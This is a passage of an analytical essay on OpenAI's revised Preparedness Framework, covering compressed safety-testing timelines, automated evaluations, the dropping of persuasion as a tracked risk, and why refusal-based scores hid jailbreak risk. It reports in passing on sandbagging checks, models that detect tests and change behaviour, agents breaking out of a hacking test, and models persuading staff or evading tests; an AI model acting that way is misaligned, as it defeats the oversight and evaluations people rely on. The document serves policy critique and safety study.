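The pace stayed high afterwards, though not quite as high as that winter. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Thinking 210 days later, on 5 March 2026. Excluding mini versions, the OpenAI release notes for those months list seven new models after GPT-5, an average of one every 30 days: GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 was available to developers by 25 April 2026, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog, at most 51 days after GPT-5.4.

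These counts depend on how you define a new model. When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3, because o3-pro is the same underlying model and just reasons for longer. OpenAI also changes its models without renaming them. On 29 April 2025, it withdrew a recent update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable. In June, it withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content, a problem OpenAI had missed before release. No team of experts could examine every such update by hand.

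### The report that testing had shrunk to days

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published version 2, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, including OpenAI staff and outside testers (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). OpenAI had allowed six months for GPT-4, but some testers of o3 had less than a week. The newspaper also reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, which makes the difference matter more (TechBriefly, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns*, 2025).

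OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* quotes Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, who told the Financial Times that it had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. But one current tester called the shorter tests reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

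When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's practices were still "really rigorous", suggested that the description of reduced testing was not "very fair", and pointed to the updated framework. The framework doesn't settle the matter, because it sets no minimum testing time. The beta, which OpenAI published nine months after releasing GPT-4, didn't set one either. OpenAI had never promised to test for months, so the story describes a change in practice rather than a broken rule.

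The comparison between six months and a few days may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 117 days before the launch, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote then that safety testing was starting. The company therefore had some version of o3 to test for almost four months. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had run scalable evaluations throughout training and on several intermediate versions. The testers could still be right about how long they had with the versions they received. If both accounts are accurate, the shortage of time mainly affected the human testers, whose slower work OpenAI needed to check its automated results.

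The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI often tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training ends. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. According to the o1 system card, OpenAI ran the preparedness tests for that model on a near-final checkpoint and applied the results to the released version, which differed mainly by following instructions and formats better.

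OpenAI considered those improvements incremental, but even incremental improvements can change the results of a test for dangerous capabilities. A few months later, in the o3 system card, OpenAI attributed o3-mini's low score on reproducing its employees' code partly to poor instruction following, and some of o3's progress in hacking to better instruction following. It ran a final set of automated tests on the versions of o3 and o4-mini it meant to launch. This is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's second reason, because tests that take little effort let the company check the actual product as well as an earlier version.

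Automation does not answer another of the testers' complaints. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to test copies of a model trained further for a specific misuse, such as making a biological weapon, but it had done so only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's account of the Financial Times story. In version 2, OpenAI still promises to test a version that hardly ever refuses, but it mentions further training only as an example of a test for when it releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Obsolete reported. OpenAI may have good reasons to match its tests to what an attacker could do. But the specialized copies required custom data, outside experts and time, so dropping them also made it easier to keep up with frequent releases.

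### What outside testers could do in two weeks

METR, the nonprofit that estimated how long a task o3 could complete, had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, which was more than it had been getting. It had received an early version of o1 about ten days before release and GPT-4.5 only a week before, as METR wrote at the time. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what o1 could do. Small changes to the software around the model raised its scores considerably, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

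METR had days to test each model, as the Financial Times reported, though this was more time than it had for GPT-4.5. It tested earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini and saw only some of OpenAI's internal results. According to the summary in OpenAI's system card, METR warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model. It suggested testing models during development and checking for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. METR saw no sign of deliberate sandbagging in o3, but might not have been able to detect it. More days of testing at the end of development would not have removed these limits, so the length of the testing period is only part of the problem.

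Apollo Research, which tested the same models for deception, had planned up to five attempts at each sabotage task, but it managed only one in some cases and got no results for certain tests of o3. Apollo attributed this to operational constraints and treated its findings as a conservative lower bound.

The workload of outside testers had also grown. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists five evaluations that the group published in the nine weeks to 16 April 2025, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. A small nonprofit that takes no payment for this work has fewer ways to speed up its tests than a company that can buy more computing power, and each laboratory that releases models more often adds to its workload.

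The problem persisted into the summer of 2026. Some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they were getting days where they had once had weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these difficulties to companies giving access voluntarily, so that testers have to stay on good terms with them. These complaints concern the whole industry, so they can't show how OpenAI behaved, but they suggest that automated tests inside the companies had not freed up much time for outside testers.

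OpenAI later tried to make outside testing less dependent on launch dates. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), METR, Apollo and two other organizations were beginning to assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

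### How much the automated tests could carry

Automation let OpenAI test its models on a scale that human experts could not repeat for each new release. According to the o3 card, OpenAI gave the models 16 attempts at each of more than 100 hacking challenges, or over 1,600 attempts per model. It also ran its simulated attack on an online shop 30 times at each level of help.

But some of the tests were already becoming saturated. A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. OpenAI had turned questions from its job interviews into 18 coding problems, and o3 and o4-mini solved nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that this test seemed saturated and wrote that its long-form biology test was reaching saturation.

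A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the harder skill too. But once every new model passes, the test is little help in judging how close any of them is to a dangerous threshold. OpenAI pointed out that its interview questions take about an hour, whereas real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. A model with a perfect interview score might therefore still be unable to do the work of a research engineer, the ability covered by the High threshold for self-improvement.

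The obvious remedy is harder tests, which OpenAI said in the o3 card it was writing for biology and cybersecurity. But good tests take a lot of expert labour before a machine can run them. A biosecurity firm helped write the questions and marking guides for the biology test, and OpenAI checked its automated marker, a version of o1-preview, against a human expert's judgement. Costs can rise steeply as models improve. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI systems, told Axios that a client wanted a hacking test based on serious software flaws that nobody had published. Hackers can charge $50,000 to $100,000 for each such flaw.

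Automated tests can also give the wrong answer. The o3 card contains several examples from OpenAI's own work:

- o3-mini may have scored badly on the company's code changes partly because it was confused about the format for using its tools. A low score then reflects a misunderstanding, and the model may be more capable than it looks.
- The same test had marked some correct work as wrong. OpenAI fixed this, and estimated that older models might gain between one and five percentage points if it ran them again.
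- Models that can browse the web may look up the answers, which makes them seem more capable than they are.

An expert who reads through a model's attempts has a good chance of noticing such errors. OpenAI gave deep dives this role in section 1.1 of the framework and described them as periodic, but the procedure in section 3.3 sets no interval for them. OpenAI runs the scalable evaluations on every covered model and sends the results to the SAG. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that the model is not High and recommend nothing further. It can request a deep dive for more evidence, but it doesn't have to.

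This arrangement is weakest when a test makes a dangerous model look safe. A high score is likely to lead the SAG to study the model more closely, but a falsely low score may be the only evidence the group sees, and it gives them no reason to look further. The framework leaves some room for judgement, since the SAG also considers how sound the tests are. OpenAI has also used slower methods when it thought a model was near a threshold, as in the experiment with novices before the launch of ChatGPT agent. But the framework does not guarantee such careful checking for a model that passes the automated tests.

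In February 2026, OpenAI relied heavily on proxy evaluations, or stand-in tests, to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work for long periods without human direction. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that these tests had shown no such ability and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), had confirmed this. These experts could catch an obvious mistake in the tests, but their opinion is a weaker check than an experiment or an independent assessment.

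Newer models create a further difficulty because they can often tell when they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged this in late 2026. A model that recognizes a test may give the expected answers and behave differently in ordinary use. Automated tests are probably more vulnerable to this than live monitoring, since they run in artificial settings and reuse the same tasks. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use and has AI agents search for misbehaviour, in effect automating part of what it once described as deep dives.

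### Whether the faster pace was OpenAI's choice

One objection to the second reason is that it presents a business decision as an outside pressure to which safety testing must adapt. OpenAI listed more frequent deployment among the changes in its environment. New training methods made it possible to launch products two days apart, but the company chose to do so. It could have combined several improvements into one launch, or held each model back until the slower tests were finished.

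The Financial Times story supports the objection. According to Windows Central's summary, one tester said that OpenAI wanted to release its models faster because there was more demand for them. Windows Central also cited an earlier report that OpenAI had rushed the launch of GPT-4o. Reasoning training can't have caused that rush, because GPT-4o launched in May 2024, four months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. OpenAI has also shown that it can wait, since it held o3 back for almost four months after announcing it and delayed parts of Astra's development in 2026 to work on safeguards.

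Competition may have made it hard for OpenAI to wait, but the best reply to the objection is that fast, repeatable tests would be worth having even if it released models slowly. Reasoning training makes a model more capable whether or not OpenAI ever releases it. If OpenAI launched only one model a year, it would still need to know during that year whether a version in training had become dangerous. In 2026, Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying that a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal tests. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test.

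Frequent releases can also improve safety, because each model differs less from the last and the company learns from how people use it. OpenAI has long defended its approach on these grounds. In his commentary on the beta, thezvi agreed that the approach had big advantages, but warned that it is most likely to fail when capabilities jump suddenly, which is also when the danger is greatest. He also worried that a company could satisfy a list of requirements while ignoring their purpose. Automated tests with fixed passing scores are particularly vulnerable to this problem.

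The reply about internal models makes a persuasive case for automated tests, but it supports the beta better than version 2. If capabilities can change at any point in training, the testing schedule should follow capabilities, as it did in the beta, where OpenAI promised to test after any non-trivial change. OpenAI did test o3 throughout training, but version 2 requires this only when the company's forecasts call for it. OpenAI also didn't need a new framework to automate more of its testing, since it had promised in the beta to keep improving its evaluations and was already using automated tests for o1. The rewrite changed how much OpenAI could decide from a good automated result without further checks. OpenAI could have kept the faster tests and also set a minimum time for deep dives, though it would have had to launch some models later.

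## A sharper focus on severe risks, and the removal of persuasion

Of the four areas in the beta framework, OpenAI kept cybersecurity, split up CBRN and model autonomy, and removed persuasion. It presented the change as a sharper focus, based on a numerical definition of severe harm and five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it. A shorter list also makes frequent releases easier to manage, although OpenAI did not give this as a reason. Each tracked area needs its own tests, which staff have to repeat for every covered release.

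### What counts as severe

Version 2 defines severe harm as thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The beta used the same dollar threshold but referred only to "many" victims. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it set the bar high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covered lesser harms. For example, OpenAI may well want to stop a chatbot from helping a swindler empty a hundred bank accounts, but it would not use the Preparedness Framework to do so.

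A rigged election would count as severe harm only if it also killed or gravely injured people, or cost money, on that scale. OpenAI also left unclear whether thousands of injuries count if they happen one at a time in different places. Both gaps matter more for persuasion than for biological weapons, whose harm is easy to measure in deaths.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria. In simplified form, and with invented examples, they are:

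| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Would pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to the severe harm | A model coaches a novice through growing a known pathogen, and the novice releases it | A general worry that advanced AI will somehow go wrong |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Hacking, which testers can try out on simulated networks | A gradual change in how a society thinks |
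| Severe | At least one plausible scenario meets the definition of severe harm | An attack that shuts down a national power grid for weeks | The theft of one company's customer records |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people using the tools of 2021 | An amateur does what used to take a team of experts | Spam with fewer spelling mistakes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it | A deadly epidemic | A flood of fake product reviews, which shops can delete |

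OpenAI credited Meta's framework (2025), adopted on 3 February, ten weeks before the rewrite, as a partial source of these criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large American technology companies set up in 2023, presents similar ideas in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It describes the risks that deserve special rules as those with a credible pathway to extreme harm and effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible. Because the companies borrow from one another, their agreement is weak evidence that the criteria are right.

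The criteria do have a practical logic. A company can't set a threshold for something it can't test, and it has less need to prepare for harm that it could undo later. But whether a risk is measurable depends on what tests exist, and a risk that nobody can measure yet may be just as severe. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), Coggins, Saeri and colleagues object that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or "instantaneous or irremediable".

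In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further and called defending only against moves you can lay out in detail a doomed approach. He regretted that OpenAI had dropped the beta's explicit treatment of unknown unknowns. OpenAI still promised to review its list periodically and whenever it learned something significant, but a new danger gets onto the list only after someone has identified it.

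OpenAI partly answers these objections with its Research Categories, which cover capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It promised to work out how each capability could do damage, develop ways to measure it, and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. To justify leaving persuasion out of the framework entirely, OpenAI therefore also needed a reason to exclude it from the Research Categories.

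### Nuclear weapons and autonomy

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories. It explained that the basics of nuclear weapon design are public, but much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and the necessary fissile material and specialized equipment are hard to get. It concluded that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and said it would consult the US government about how to assess it.

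This argument is mainly about whether the risk can be measured, a problem OpenAI had already faced before the rewrite. According to OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, ten nuclear and radiological experts questioned a version of that model without safety training, and the company also gave its models 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, all without using classified information. OpenAI believed that the model with safeguards could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear or radiological weapon, but cautioned that its testing limited this judgement. It wrote that a full evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

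The reasoning is less convincing for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so require neither a secret warhead design nor fissile material. OpenAI called nuclear and radiological risks related but distinct, and prioritized research on nuclear risks because it expected nuclear weapons to do much more harm. That is a sensible way to order research, but it doesn't show that radiological risks fail to meet the criteria. Even so, thezvi accepted the change because he considered biology by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats.

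Thezvi objected more to what OpenAI did with model autonomy. OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category and made two other parts of the old area Research Categories: acting alone over long periods, and surviving and replicating without human help. It argued that nobody had yet described the danger from these abilities well enough to track them. Thezvi pointed to a report from that week on a new benchmark, RepliBench, which he read as showing that models were close to replicating on their own. OpenAI did list promotion to a Tracked Category as a possible response to self-replication.

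### Persuasion against the criteria

OpenAI said much less about why persuasion failed the criteria. It wrote that the framework concerns risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it didn't say which criteria they fail. Readers can check persuasion against the criteria using the beta, where OpenAI had explained why it feared critical persuasion, the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. It called this ability "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets, and interfering with democracy".

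That risk seems to meet the severity criterion easily. Someone who controls a state can start a war, and someone who can talk any engineer into giving up a password can reach the industrial systems that OpenAI worries about under cybersecurity. OpenAI may have come to doubt that any model could be so persuasive, but it did not say so. The new definition matters more at the beta's high level, where the model matches a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A manipulated election might do enormous damage without killing thousands of people. But the criterion requires only one plausible scenario of severe harm in the whole area, and there are several at the critical level.

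OpenAI also held self-improvement to a looser standard than persuasion. It wrote that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have severely harmful consequences that are hard to predict, and it tracks self-improvement without specifying them. The route from persuasion to mass harm is at least as easy to describe.

Persuasion can meet OpenAI's net new criterion even though propaganda and fraud are ancient, because the criterion also covers outcomes that people could already bring about, if AI lets them do so on a larger scale or at a lower cost. The beta defined persuasion in these terms, noting that strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort and that a model could produce any content up to its level of ability at almost no cost.

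An experiment published in June 2026 provides stronger evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human. The AI systems, which included two of OpenAI's models, beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had chosen the issues, averaged eight hours of paid research, and could win cash prizes.

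The AI systems won largely because they could write more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A campaign with a limited staff could not have bought that many words from skilled people in 2021, so persuasion easily meets this criterion.

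Whether persuasion is measurable is harder to judge. OpenAI had been rating it under the beta, and later research has found measurable differences between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. But experiments with thousands of paid participants are slow and would be hard to repeat for every release. OpenAI's criterion also requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, so a reliable ranking of models is not enough.

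There is now good evidence that short experiments don't do this. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people in three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single conversation moved it by 21. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through a debate.

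In the o3-mini card, OpenAI had worried about the opposite error, warning that using a model for weeks or months might affect people in ways that its tests would miss. On this one policy, longer exposure had much less effect than a short debate. A widely used chatbot that caused a one-point shift could still decide a close election, but a company could hardly work that out from a test before release. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tadepalli (2026) found no evidence that the persuasive power seen in studies had carried over into the real world. All of this evidence came out more than a year after the rewrite, so it supports OpenAI's decision only in hindsight.

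According to thezvi, the only criterion that could technically exclude persuasion is the one about instantaneous or irremediable harm. People can hear the other side and change their minds, and the effects of persuasion fade. When Hackenburg's team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could raise as well as lower participants' belief in conspiracy theories they were unsure about, but later corrections reversed the increase.

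In reply, thezvi argues that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people not to correct the harm. It could also convince them that it was not dangerously persuasive, which would defeat the tests as well. This is speculative, but it follows directly from the beta's description of a model that can convince almost anyone.

A more ordinary problem is that a belief can fade after someone has acted on it, and some consequences, such as a leaked secret or an election result, are hard to reverse. Hackenburg and colleagues also had AI and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. Four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new decision about giving, but the charity still had the money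 from the first.

The best case for dropping persuasion from the Tracked Categories is therefore that it is hard to measure. But OpenAI wrote that capabilities needing more research before they can be measured rigorously belong in the Research Categories, and it put nuclear weapons there, so this difficulty can't explain why it left persuasion off both lists. OpenAI also wrote that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". That may be true of fake news, but it only addresses who should respond, and OpenAI tracks biological risks even though it also wants governments to prepare for pandemics.

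### Usage rules in place of tests

OpenAI continued to work on persuasion. It pointed to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and to its investigations of influence operations. It also supported labels that show where online content comes from. These measures seem poorly suited to the risk of persuasion in a private conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

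The change affected testing immediately. OpenAI had rated o3-mini medium for persuasion in January 2025, but the system card for o3 and o4-mini has no persuasion rating. OpenAI still tested whether the models refused to write extremist propaganda (o4-mini refused 28 of 30 requests), but a refusal test doesn't measure how persuasive a model is when it complies.

Under the old framework, even a medium rating for persuasion led OpenAI to increase its monitoring for persuasion risks and to teach its reasoning models a new way of refusing political persuasion tasks. It now uses much the same tools outside the framework. OpenAI gave up the measurement and the rule that a high score would block a release.

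An AI safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn, asking for anonymity because his employer had not authorized him to speak. He thought it reasonable to address malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than a biological or cyber attack. The findings on conspiracy theories support his point about ambivalence, since the same skill served both to mislead people and to correct them, and testing a model for that skill would not show which of the two its users intended.

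Those findings also suggest that restrictions on a model's behaviour can work. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. But rules and monitoring are aimed at users, whom OpenAI can ban, and they offer little protection against a misaligned model that persuades OpenAI's own staff. Two Research Categories still cover parts of that danger. One includes deception to undermine safeguards, and the other includes social engineering by a model acting alone.

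The critics Goldman and Kahn interviewed disagreed with OpenAI for different reasons. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and other institutes, called the framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris". She said persuasion could be existentially dangerous to individuals, such as children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. This is an objection to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since a capability can ruin many lives one by one without fitting a scenario with thousands of victims. OpenAI could answer that it handles such cases outside the framework, but it makes no promise there to withhold a model that proves too persuasive.

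Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs", and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. He offered no evidence about the company's motives, but he was right that models were becoming more persuasive. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who was more neutral, thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, and noted that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

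That power might by now have caused OpenAI trouble under the beta. A model reached medium if it was as persuasive as a conversation with a typical, randomly chosen person, and the AI systems in the 2026 experiments beat such people by 8.2 points. The beta also gave one-to-one grassroots conversation as an example of strong persuasion, and the AI systems beat canvassers who do this professionally. OpenAI would have had to decide whether this amounted to a "country-wide change agent", which is unclear because such a person also needs an audience. If the score had stayed high after mitigation, the beta would have forbidden the release. The critical level still looks distant, since just over half of the people who had opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to an AI.

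### How much the shorter list leaves out

Coggins and colleagues tried to measure the framework's coverage systematically. They used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories, and looked for the ones that version 2 addresses. They also did an affordance analysis, a method social scientists developed to study what objects let people do. They asked whether each relevant passage demands an action from OpenAI's leaders (meaning, in their scheme, that nobody can work around it), requests it, encourages it or merely allows it.

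According to one analysis, version 2 requests some evaluation in three of 24 risk categories: cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities in AI systems, and failures of governance. It requests research in three more and only allows evaluation in the other 18, which include disinformation and influence at scale, as well as fraud and targeted manipulation. Nothing in the framework is mandatory, because the chief executive can overrule the safety advisers and nobody outside the company enforces the policy.

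The count makes the framework look narrower than it is. Several of the omitted categories, such as unequal performance across social groups, are serious problems but were never likely to kill thousands of people. OpenAI also tests for some of them elsewhere, as the researchers acknowledge. And any voluntary policy, including the beta, would fail a test that requires demands nobody can work around.

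The researchers analysed only version 2, so we can't tell from their count how much the rewrite changed. But the beta required persuasion tests, and OpenAI had named scams, social engineering and elections among its reasons for them. If analysed the same way, the beta would probably have covered both categories on influence and manipulation.

Regulation has since brought the subject back. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document on the Californian and European rules, listed "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The document also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, since its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

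The new category, "harmful manipulation", is narrower than "persuasion". *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their judgement by deceiving them. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as examples. This avoids one weakness of the old category, which gave a model that persuaded people with honest arguments the same score as one that persuaded them equally well by lying.

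But OpenAI has not gone back to testing models against a threshold. The document lists tiers of increasingly dangerous capabilities for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing before it, which is close to what the anonymous researcher had told Goldman and Kahn thirteen months earlier. This is a clearer reason than any OpenAI gave in April 2025. Yet in the same document, OpenAI promises to keep researching nuclear and radiological threats, which it also says it cannot fully study, and the Preparedness Framework still has no equivalent Research Category for persuasion.

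## What OpenAI said it had learned from using the beta

OpenAI's fourth reason for the rewrite was experience, but in section 1.1 of version 2, OpenAI reported no findings from its year of work on safety frameworks. The nearest thing to findings is in the change log at the back, where OpenAI explained in a phrase or two why it was changing parts of the beta. Four entries amount to lessons:

| Subject | Under the beta | In version 2 | OpenAI's explanation |
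|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical | The lower two were "not operationally involved" in the work |
| Judging protections | Rerun the capability tests on the protected model | Assess each safeguard separately | The old method was a "flawed approach" |
| Emergencies | Safety drills, preferably at least once a year | Continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards | The new approach is "more durable" |
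| Records | One scorecard | A Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | The two reports support informed decisions about very capable models |

### The low and medium levels

Dropping the low and medium levels left in place the line at which OpenAI has to hold back a release. Under the beta, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower, so the model had to score below high. The beta's rules on security, release and further development treated low and medium models the same. In that narrow sense, OpenAI was right that the two levels had no practical effect.

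But OpenAI's staff had acted on the difference. For example, they stepped up monitoring for two of o3-mini's risks "given their Medium risk levels". After OpenAI rated deep research medium for cybersecurity, it concluded, under the heading "Implications of Medium Risk", that the model's hacking skills called for more evaluation, monitoring and mitigation. Seven weeks later, it described the levels as not operationally involved. OpenAI might have taken the same steps based on the test scores alone, but it published nothing to show this.

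A better argument for dropping the medium level is that it no longer distinguished one model from another. o3-mini was rated medium in three of the four areas, and deep research in all four. thezvi accepted that every decent model would now be at least medium, but still regretted the change because the levels had given outsiders a scale. He had used them to rate GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, at about 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion, where 1 meant low and 4 meant critical. Under version 2, OpenAI said only that o3 fell short of high, so readers have to work out by how much from the individual test results.

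### How a refusal could pass for safety

The "flawed approach" was the beta's method of calculating a post-mitigation score. A made-up example shows the flaw. Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus and treat 60 correct answers as a sign of high risk. Without safeguards, the model gets 80 right, so its pre-mitigation score is high. OpenAI then trains the model to refuse such questions, and the testers ask all 100 again. The model refuses 98 and answers two correctly. Its post-mitigation score falls to medium or lower, so the beta allows OpenAI to release it.

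However, the model can still give all 80 correct answers to a user who finds a wording that gets past the refusals. The first test measured what the model could do, and the second measured how often it helped someone who asked plainly. Neither measured how hard it is to get past the refusals, which matters most if the user is a terrorist.

Something similar happened with o3-mini, although that model was not dangerous enough for it to matter. OpenAI had the model try to order synthetic DNA through a web browser. The unprotected version scored 92% and the protected version scored zero. But the protected version scored 92% at finding the genetic sequence of an Ebola virus online, so it could still use websites and presumably refused to place the order.

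In the same month, OpenAI let the public attack a nearly finished o3-mini in a jailbreaking contest run by the company Gray Swan. The contest covered subjects such as extremism and illicit advice, and attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on average. If every attempt had an independent 3.6% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once.

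The SAG seems to have known that refusals were weak evidence. It gave the protected o3-mini the same ratings as the unprotected one, "to err on the side of caution". This is the best published sign that OpenAI learned the lesson from its own practice, though the company did not cite it or explain the flaw in the change log. A critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, explained the flaw in a footnote to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He called the beta's approach to misuse "deeply confused" because it ignored jailbreaks, and thought version 2 had fixed it.

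In the beta, OpenAI had already promised to look for the "worst known case" both before and after adding protections, and a tester who took that seriously would have tried jailbreaks. OpenAI could have fixed part of the problem by following its own instructions more strictly.

Even with better attacks, rerunning capability tests would still miss protections that leave the model's answers unchanged. A model gets the same score if OpenAI offers it only to vetted laboratories, or catches and bans people who misuse it. The old method therefore gave too much credit to refusals and none to monitoring or restricted access, even though the beta suggested restricted access as a protection. OpenAI made a related point in the first entry of the change log, that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

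In version 2, staff instead decide how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. They might measure refusals by how much effort testers need to get past them, and monitoring by how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak or how many accounts a tester can open without being noticed.

### What the flaw says about the old limit

The beta allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored high before mitigation, as long as it scored medium or lower afterward. If the beta had barred every model that first scored above medium, OpenAI would have had no reason to test a model again after protecting it. This misreading of the rule is older than the coverage of version 2. In 2023, Axios explained that each model would get two scores, but gave the limit as medium without saying which score it applied to. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI,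 wrongly said that OpenAI would not release a model that scored high before mitigation or medium after it.

The beta would have allowed OpenAI to release the virus model in the example above. Its limit was weaker than many readers thought, and OpenAI was about to depend on that limit because it expected a model to reach "high" soon. OpenAI has not said when it noticed the problem.

Of the lessons OpenAI described, the need to stop relying on post-mitigation scores is the most convincing reason for a rewrite. OpenAI had already planned safeguards early and automated its tests under the beta, but dropping those scores required changing the rule that decided releases. It also had good reason to make the change before its first High model, though that explains the approximate timing better than the exact date.

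thezvi agreed that version 2 made no functional change to the treatment of High models, but still called it a large retreat. Because the beta had not spelled out how to bring a model's risk down, he had hoped OpenAI would conclude that it had to remove the dangerous capability itself.

### Two reports, and no stated level of confidence

The paired reports follow from the same lesson. They separate what the model can do from how well OpenAI can prevent harm, so a good result on one no longer hides a bad result on the other. OpenAI's blog post described Capabilities Reports as "formerly known as" the scorecard, so only the Safeguards Report is really new. In it, staff must also estimate the remaining risk and note any weaknesses in their evidence.

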